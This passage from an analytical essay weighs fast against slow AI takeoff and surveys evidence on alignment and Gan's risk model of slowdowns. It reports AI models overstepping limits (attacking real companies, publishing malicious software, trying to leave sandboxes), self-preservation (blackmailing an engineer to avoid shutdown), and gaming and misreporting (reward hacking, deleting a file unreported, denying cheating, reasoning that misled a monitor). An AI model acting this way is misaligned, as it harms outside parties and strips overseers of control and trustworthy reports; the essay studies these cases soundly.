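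### The wider economy

Official statistics show no acceleration comparable to Anthropic's. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double, while Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years.

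This is not much evidence against a fast takeoff by the two-year definition. The feedback loop can run inside a few AI companies while most businesses work much as before, and it would barely show up in national statistics. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay roughly on trend until very late, so he would predict ordinary productivity figures.

The figures are more directly relevant to whether takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense. If superintelligence arrived in the late 2020s and world output then doubled during 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to have already doubled over the four years from 2026 to 2029. That is still arithmetically possible after a weak first year. Growth of 3%, 10%, 25% and 42% in successive years would be enough, but the economy would have to start speeding up almost at once.

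## What counts as aligned, and what present AI systems show

A takeoff of under two years could still go well if the superintelligence it produces is aligned. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so any estimate of the chance of alignment has to start from how today's AI systems behave and how companies train them.

### What the definition requires

Alignment, as defined above, depends on what an AI reliably tries to do. People also use the word loosely for AI that does well in tests, is under control or has good values, but none of these guarantees alignment.

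Suppose two AI bookkeepers have equally clean records. One keeps honest accounts because its owner wants them. The other keeps honest accounts because auditors check its work, and would stop if the audits stopped. Only the first is aligned, but more audits of the same kind would not distinguish them, because both would pass.

Control concerns what people can do to an AI, such as monitoring it, confining it or switching it off. An unaligned AI can be under control if it is weak enough and confined well enough. An aligned AI might work too fast for anyone to check, leaving people entirely dependent on its aims. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic treats alignment as one of several layers of safety and says its models should behave appropriately when the others fail. A superintelligence might get past all the other layers.

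An AI with good values can still be unaligned. If an AI secretly gave its owner's savings to famine relief, it would be pursuing an aim its owner never gave it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a test question in which an AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' official specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while only appearing to follow the specification. The first answer counts as aligned, whether or not the AI's values are better than the developers'. It is usually easier to find out what somebody intended than to agree on which values are good, as people who would rather define alignment as having good values would have to do.

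### Hard cases

An AI loyal to a small group is aligned if that group is entitled to direct it, however bad the group's plans are. If a dozen executives used an obedient superintelligence to seize a country, the AI would be working as intended, so aligned AI can lead to terrible outcomes. But if a few engineers secretly train a company's AI to serve them instead of the company, the AI is better classed as unaligned. It does what some of its developers intended, but it deceives the people entitled to direct it.

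A benevolent superintelligence that does nothing to stop other companies from building unaligned ones is still aligned if its owners never asked it to interfere. An AI that sabotaged rival laboratories on its own initiative would be unaligned, even if the sabotage saved lives. One aligned system therefore doesn't make the world safe. If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. The harm from a single failure would depend partly on how far ahead the aligned systems are.

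An AI may also behave well until its situation changes, either because it was waiting for its chance or because its good habits don't carry over to the new situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Imitation is enough to explain these results without assuming that the agents had a hidden plan.

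"Reliably" has to mean that the AI behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, because every system fails in some contrived situation. A superintelligence may be the first AI to meet a situation in which nobody can check its work or correct it. If it behaves well only because people can correct it, it was unaligned before it reached that situation, even if it had never done anything wrong.

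### How training can produce unintended aims

Developers can't write aims directly into a modern AI model. They train it, and any aims it has come from that training.

Some of the influence comes from pretraining, because the training text includes a lot of writing about AI. Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied only this part of the text. Their standard model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the text, cut the rate to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. The benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI lasted after the models went through the same further training to become assistants. But the tests were multiple-choice questions, and the models were far smaller than leading ones, so the effect could be weaker in practice.

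In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever in the model led to a high score. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another AI. A good result earns the same score whatever the model's reason for producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example: researchers rewarded a game-playing AI for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

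Even a small flaw in grading can lead training to favour the wrong aim. Suppose honest work passes the tests on 40% of coding tasks, but 5% of tasks have a shortcut that passes the tests 90% of the time without solving the task. A model that takes the shortcut whenever there is one passes 42.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a model that always works honestly. Training therefore favours the model that takes shortcuts, even though the two behave identically on 95% of tasks.

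This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it. When they miss it during training, the model gets rewarded for cheating.

A model may learn something narrow from this, such as a habit of skipping difficult tests. It may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The developers did not intend this aim, but it is hard to notice while the grader rewards what they want. The model might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims.

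To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded coding style A and the company's leaders preferred style B. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used style A in, say, 80% of its programs and the second copy used it in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that tended to use the leaders' preferred style would have a negative gap.

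The gap tended to grow from the early snapshots to the late ones, while the model's preferences among other authorities stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The late snapshot's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the model's honesty had early in training. Safety training might have reduced the effect in the released model, but the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a leading model to put its grader ahead of its developers.

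Flawed grading doesn't explain every failure. In about 0.025% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Some of the tasks in these episodes had no proper solution. If training had been rewarding this behaviour, it should have become more common, but it became rarer as training went on.

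### The incidents at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. Some took drastic steps, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). It was hard to know whether a model would do such things outside a story. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment is more informative because it covers harm to real companies.

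The company investigated four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The four incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to get into a real company's database.

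In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps.

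The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. An unambiguous notice that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

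Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It took some action against the company in about 69% of replays. The rate fell to about 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not allowed, and to zero when the user gave the instruction.

These models kept working on the exercises they had been given, did not try to conceal what they had done, and were not pursuing a larger aim of their own. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders only after its task had become impossible and it had tried and failed to exit. But this was still a failure of alignment, because the models put finishing the task ahead of what their developers intended. Anthropic did not want its models to attack outsiders, and they often continued despite clear evidence that they might be doing so.

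Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as severe. Few of those runs would have given a model the same opportunity, so this doesn't mean that such behaviour happens once in 100 million runs. To compare models, Anthropic recreated the opportunity in simulations. The results below come from one set of exercises with no permitted solution and another in which the model had to test the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, to finish its task.

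| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The differences between models are more informative than the percentages. In the exercises with no permitted solution, an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which would make harmful actions more common than in ordinary use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The newer models might therefore be more careful in a real system than these figures suggest, or they might make the same mistake that Mythos 5 did.

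### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Independent testers have found cheating in models from several companies. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark that scores 20 models by the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

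OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The large differences between Google's models suggest that current methods don't inevitably produce cheating. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. Nor can we tell from a low score why a model behaved well, because a reward-seeker that expected the testers to penalise cheating could score as well as an aligned model.

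The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests of five leading models. It counted any action that went outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited, and it had not prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. These are probably underestimates, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that models often failed to admit their cheating when questioned, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Gray Swan reports much lower figures for newer OpenAI models, but these do not establish that cheating has declined, because the two organisations used different tasks and definitions.

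### Misalignment from narrow training

Cheating on a task is a limited failure, but researchers have also found that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they call emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available weights. They trained one copy of each of the 12 on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of any further training. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and another AI scored the answers. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone betrayed their trust.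 The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

GPT-4o again became more misaligned, but only 2 of the other 12 models did so in both training runs, and 3 more did so in one. The 2 models affected in both runs were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across all the models, the effect tended to grow with size, with a correlation of 0.67. In the affected runs, bad behaviour usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping training just before it appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the model would have learned about the task.

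The study partly supports both optimists and pessimists. Developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping earlier, and they lose little by doing so. However, the risk was highest in the largest models, and the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. With only thirteen models, the size trend is weak evidence about superintelligence.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so a single misalignment score can hide important differences. For a forecast of takeoff, deception matters more than rudeness, because a deceptive AI can hide its other faults.

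### Two readings of the evidence

On the optimistic reading, present models mostly follow instructions, and developers can correct their flaws. Opus 4.7 stopped when it received a clear order. Mythos 5's successors did much better in the simulations, and Anthropic has a possible explanation. While training Mythos 5, the company had early versions of tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that something was impossible. It left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Researchers later took the model from midway through its training, trained it with more of these tasks, and scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the midway model, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained with more of these tasks.

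There is also evidence that such improvements can spread. Biased reasoning declined in Anthropic's newer models before the company was closely tracking it. Separately, Anthropic had automated researchers work on ten alignment failures and described the results as early positive signals, though it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

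On the pessimistic reading, good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave. An AI that developers can watch and retrain has a reason to behave well whatever its aims. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or to behave well only under supervision. If an aligned model has a 95% chance of passing every test and the other kind 90%, a perfect record raises the probability of alignment from 50% to just over 51%. Correcting the model when it fails may not help either. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against bad behaviour might only change what a reward-seeker believes the grader rewards.

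Pessimists can also point out that Anthropic corrected these flaws only after they had caused harm. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious. In the worst incident, one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

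But the visible failures are also some evidence against the most pessimistic view, in which an AI skilfully hides its aims until it can take over. Such an AI would have good reason not to leave a full record of an attack on a real company. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's list of known cases, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. No agent in the listed cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. Present models look careless and too intent on finishing their tasks, and they show little sign of following long-term plans of their own.

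None of the models in these tests is aligned by the strict definition, since even the best of them sometimes cheats. The optimists have the better case on whether developers can correct known flaws in present systems. They have much less evidence that the corrections would last in an AI more capable than the people correcting it, which the definition requires at the end of a takeoff. A high probability of aligned superintelligence therefore needs a further argument, such as that developers will find better methods or have enough time to apply them. A probability close to zero isn't justified either, because training clearly changes how models behave in new situations.

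### What would separate the two readings

It would be useful to measure the grader gap in finished models, after all their safety training. If the gap stayed small as companies used more reinforcement learning, low cheating rates would be better evidence of alignment. The pessimists expect models to have excellent test scores and a large grader gap.

Failures that developers did not anticipate are more informative than those they already test for, because a company can train against a published benchmark until its model passes. The optimistic reading will become more credible if the next few generations of models are much more capable and still produce fewer and milder unexpected failures in real use. It will become less credible if benchmark scores keep improving while serious incidents continue. A fair comparison would have to account for how much people used the models and how closely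 anyone was looking for failures.

If an AI clearly disabled its monitoring to protect an aim that nobody gave it, outside any test designed to provoke this, that would be strong evidence for the pessimists. The absence of such a case is weaker evidence against their view, because weak models may be unable to do this and strong ones might do it undetected.

Researchers can't safely test how a powerful AI behaves when nobody can correct it. They could instead try to convince a weaker model that nobody can correct it, perhaps with invented documents like those Højmark and colleagues used, and see whether its behaviour changes. Good behaviour would be reassuring only if the model believed the documents, and Anthropic warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

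## Whether a slower takeoff makes aligned AI more likely

Nobody knows whether corrections that work on current AI systems would still work on AI more capable than the people correcting it. A slower takeoff would give developers more time to find out, and to try other methods when one failed. But people would also spend longer living with powerful AI that nobody fully understands. Whether the extra time helps overall depends on how much people learn during it and on what makes the takeoff slow.

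### What researchers could do with more time

Safety researchers today don't know what form dangerous AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless, a problem Cotton-Barratt and Ord call nearsightedness. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Many more people would also work on safety. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the danger to look imminent by then, and think public support could match or exceed that for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might grow hundreds of times over.

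A hundred times as many researchers would not make a hundred times as much progress, because some work has to happen in sequence. A team that needs six months to train a model, watch it in use and then revise its methods can do this three times in an 18-month takeoff and twelve times in a six-year one, however many people it employs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the quantity of work matters more than having time to do it in sequence, but a slow takeoff offers both.

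Time also helps people find out how dangerous a technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a risky technology, distinguishes this benefit from having more time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research or new laws. The harm may be harder to reduce once the technology is in large-scale use, which is a reason for some of the delay to come early.

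Engineers usually make a technology safe by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If AI improves gradually, no single release has to be perfect, because the next one can correct its mistakes. This argument depends on the size of the steps between systems as well as on the length of the takeoff. Suppose two takeoffs each last four years. In the first, developers build eight models, each somewhat better than the last. In the second, AI barely improves until a single leap in the final month. Both are slow by the two-year convention, but only the first gives developers repeated chances to check their expectations against results. Developers might learn more from a one-year takeoff in small steps than from a four-year takeoff that ends in a leap.

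### When early systems mislead

Trial and error works only on failures that people notice and survive. Companies have a strong incentive to fix faults their customers complain about, and much less incentive to look for the rest. If a company removes nine tenths of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones, its AI will seem far safer than it is. Adaptive AI might also learn to hide its faults. Several years of steadily better-behaved models could then make people more confident but not much safer.

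Safety fixes for early AI systems may also be too specific to apply to more advanced ones. Engineers could make a self-driving car safe with a thousand small corrections, such as a preference for looking at street signs, but none of these would help align an AI that designs its own successor. A slow takeoff could therefore produce a great deal of safety work that improves individual products but does little to align superintelligence.

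Pessimists argue mainly from the difference between AI that could not take control if it tried and AI that could. People can correct mistakes in the weaker systems, but they can't safely practice on the stronger ones, because a mistake would be irreversible. On this view, even a slow takeoff allows only one attempt at aligning AI that could take control. Optimists reply that there may be no single moment when AI becomes able to take control. Control might pass to AI gradually, across many systems, with people able to contain each failure before the next system arrived. Pessimists answer that a gradual transfer can also become irreversible, possibly without anyone noticing.

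Even if the pessimists are right that there is only one real attempt at aligning an AI that could take control, practice on weaker systems should improve the odds. How much it helps depends on how similar those systems are to that AI. The essay *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* accepts a smooth takeoff for the sake of argument, and still concludes that people would have to solve some hard alignment problems deeply and early. Once AI systems make most of the decisions, events could move hundreds or thousands of times faster than human decision-making, so several slow years beforehand would not guarantee that people have time to think later.

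### Whether institutions would respond

Governments need time to pass laws, hire inspectors and negotiate with each other. They are also more likely to notice a dangerous project if its AI improves over years rather than weeks. But they may not use the time well, because people grow complacent about risks they have lived with for a while. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 5% a year, there is still a 77% chance of getting through five years without one, and by then many people will have concluded that the warnings were false.

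A slow takeoff may have no obvious point at which people would stop and check for danger. Physicists had such a point before the first nuclear test, when they calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN switched on its particle collider, when others examined whether it could cause a disaster. If each new AI model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may never decide that one needs an exceptional review. Meanwhile, investors and public services would come to depend on AI, so stopping would become more disruptive every year.

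Slow progress also gives more people access to powerful AI. In a very fast takeoff, the outcome may depend on how careful one or two companies are, whereas a takeoff lasting several years gives less careful companies and hostile governments time to catch up. Even Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who see some advantages in having many systems, think it is unclear whether this makes the outcome better overall.

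The last objection is that small risks add up. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each month and that nobody learns anything that would reduce it. The risk is then about 16% over an 18-month takeoff and about 50% over a 69-month one. The slower takeoff is about three times as dangerous because it exposes people to the same monthly risk for longer. Whether delay helps depends on how this added risk compares with the benefit of what people learn in the extra time.

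### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The takeoff model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes this comparison. It follows AI from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, as capability F rises from 0 to 1. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control, which Gan attributes to misalignment. The hazard is the monthly rate of this catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet.

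The hazard has two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. It depends on how much capability the developers add, however long they take to add it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering: each day spent high up is dangerous, and so is each stretch climbed. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that reduces both. The hazard λ at any moment is

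λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the capability gained per month. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

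Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has to cross a fifth of the capability range, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.4 per unit of capability. At full speed the crossing takes four months, so state hazard and step hazard each contribute 0.08, for a total of 0.16. At half speed it takes eight months. State hazard's contribution doubles to 0.16 but step hazard's stays at 0.08, so the total rises to 0.24. Without learning, slowing down can only increase the total. If researchers learned enough in the extra time to halve the hazard throughout, the total would instead fall to 0.12.

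Learning by itself isn't enough to justify delay, though. Suppose the hazard would be a constant 1% a month, as before, but each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, the rate Gan uses. The risk is then about 9% over 18 months and 11% over 69. The longer takeoff is still slightly worse because the danger on any given date is the same in both cases, and the longer one lasts more months. Delay reduces risk when it postpones more dangerous AI systems until people know more about making them safe.

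### What the model gives for a slow takeoff

Gan's main numbers come from a worked example by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*. In this example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of leading to irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, reduces this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it at an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Lifland and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

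A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that this is half state hazard and half step hazard, and that three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability range. At full speed, AI crosses that half in the last three months. By the end, the hazard is so high that a month at that level would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

The model also needs a rate at which people learn. To set it, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues, and calculates how productive that research must be to lower the risk to 40%. The result is the 8.3% a month used above. Over a year, learning at this rate reduces all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been, so 1.386 falls to 0.493. Keeping the first AI in use for the extra year adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds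 to a 40% probability.

Gan uses the model to compare companies that race with companies that follow a common rule. The rule requires every company to devote the same share of compute to capability research, and Gan chooses the share that is best for the companies jointly. All the arrangements below devote 5% of compute to safety research.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
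|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies with no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

In the main comparison, the common rule lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%. It does this by cutting the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%. AI still advances because total compute doubles every six months. After 69 months the companies would have about 2,900 times their initial compute, so even 0.06% of it would be more than three times what they originally used for capability research.

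Gan also gives a lower case, in which the full-speed risk is 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's figure for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, between 5% and 10%.

These percentages follow from a scenario whose inputs are mostly judgments or assumptions, so they are not estimates of the real risk. Delay is worthwhile in Gan's model because safety research removes danger, but nobody has measured how much a month of research removes. If it removes none, slowing down always increases the risk in the model. If safety research is only a quarter less productive than assumed, the common rule still brings the risk down to 7.4%, because the companies slow down even more.

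Gan's value may be too high. Lifland and colleagues expect that a safety-case regime would buy time and also encourage companies to use safer but less efficient designs, monitor their AI more closely and withdraw models that misbehave. Gan attributes the whole improvement from 75% to 40% to a pause, although part of it would come from these other measures. The main case also assumes that everything people learn from weak AI remains fully useful against stronger AI, which pessimists about early systems deny.

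The catastrophe in Gan's model also differs from unaligned superintelligence. The model counts danger only until top-expert-dominating AI arrives, because Gan assumes that such AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. Someone who expects most of the danger to come later can accept all the model's calculations and still think that the risk remaining after a 69-month takeoff is far above 6%.

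### More safety research without more time

A fast takeoff can have some of the advantages of a slow one. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), companies move compute from their customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. Capability research continues at full speed, so takeoff still lasts 18 months. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

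If companies worked harder on safety, a fast takeoff could therefore be considerably safer than the default. But 51% is still far above what the common rule achieves, because safety research needs more than compute. In Gan's model, half of ordinary safety learning comes with time, for example from studying AI already in use, and needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles it. These proportions are also assumptions, but it is reasonable to think that more spending can't fully replace time.

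### When a delay is most useful

Lifland and colleagues would rather use a limited delay late in the takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI could help with safety research. They criticise fixed limits on research compute partly because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* similarly recommends accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages to leave more time for making the eventual handoff to AI safe.

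In Gan's basic scenario, the opposite policy works better. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later pause does better. Safety knowledge gained early protects people for the rest of the takeoff, and waiting does little harm while AI is weak. After about month 16 of a full-speed takeoff, an extra month at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the AI in use is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

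Gan also tests assumptions closer to those of Lifland and colleagues. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of what people learn early loses its value by the end, the best time moves only to month two. With both changes, it moves to month nine, when a pause cuts the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. In this model, the timing of a pause matters much less than whether early knowledge lasts. The result might be different if Gan also counted danger after top-expert-dominating AI, because there would be much more danger left for late knowledge to reduce.

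### How competition affects the choice

Companies might not slow down even if a slow takeoff would be better for all of them. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must lower cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Companies acting together accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving their profits later. A company racing against two rivals requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. This is mostly because delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but also because the company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

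The model gives little reason to rely on one company's restraint. If one of the three companies alone adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut their own share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three.

Other economists are somewhat more hopeful. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which rivals should slow down if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer path. Gan finds that rivals may or may not follow a small slowdown, depending on how large the prize is compared with the value of staying in business. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company keeps going whatever its rival does when risk is low, but when risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Companies in that position would need convincing evidence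 that their rivals had stopped, but no further incentive. Real companies may not reach that position if they disagree about how high the risk is.

Competition between countries also limits a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so domestic rules can allow a slowdown of about a year at most, while an international agreement could allow one of years or even decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that some domestic rules could raise the worldwide risk if a rival country kept racing. For example, a monthly cap on risk slows the leading country mainly near the end of takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

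A mutual pause avoids this problem but becomes harder to sustain over time. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed research could advance faster than before. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed after two years. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that a slowdown lasting several years would need more than an initial agreement.

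### Slow by nature and slow by choice

A takeoff could be slow because AI research runs into obstacles, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, or because people choose to go slower than they could. Two takeoffs of the same length could have quite different chances of ending in aligned AI, depending on which of these causes made them slow.

A society that chooses to slow down must have taken the danger seriously, restrained its companies and come to some arrangement with its rivals, so it would probably also spend more on safety and react better to warning signs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong political will and about ten years to use, and 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort. The plans with more time also have more safety effort, so time alone does not explain the difference in risk.

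Slow takeoffs could produce aligned AI more often than fast ones even if speed had no effect, because careful societies may be more likely to have slow takeoffs. Suppose careful societies build unaligned AI 20% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time, however long takeoff lasts. If four fifths of slow takeoffs but only one fifth of fast ones happen in careful societies, 28% of slow takeoffs and 52% of fast ones would end in unaligned AI. Slowing takeoff in a careless society would still leave it with a 60% chance of building unaligned AI.

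The bias can also make a slowdown look ineffective even when it prevented something worse. Companies and governments are most likely to slow down when something has gone wrong. If they do so mainly because their AI keeps deceiving them, slow takeoffs will include many of the cases in which alignment is hardest.

A naturally slow takeoff has some advantages over one slowed by choice. Rivals face the same obstacles, so nobody has to trust anyone else to hold back, and the slow pace doesn't depend on an agreement that could collapse. Lifland and colleagues warn that an international slowdown could leave a large stock of compute unused for capability research, which could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down.

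However, whatever slows AI research may also slow safety research. If capability researchers are waiting for chips, safety researchers may be too, and if new ideas are hard to find, that could include ideas about alignment. A takeoff that lasts six years because all research takes four times as long might produce no more safety knowledge than one that lasts 18 months. But a deliberate slowdown can hold back capability research while letting safety research continue, as Gan's common rule does.

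Gan's model therefore can't show that naturally slow takeoffs are safer. In one variation, Gan lengthens the full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36 but assumes its risk is still 75%. The calculations instead show how much a society might gain by going slower than it could.

Deliberately slowing a takeoff probably makes aligned AI more likely, as long as safety research continues and rivals slow down too. The objections describe ways this benefit could be lost, but most of them also apply to a fast takeoff, which would give people even less time to discover that a method had failed. A takeoff that is naturally slow is a weaker reason for optimism. Institutions would still have more time to act, but researchers may not make more progress on safety for each advance in capability.

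### Whether alignment affects speed

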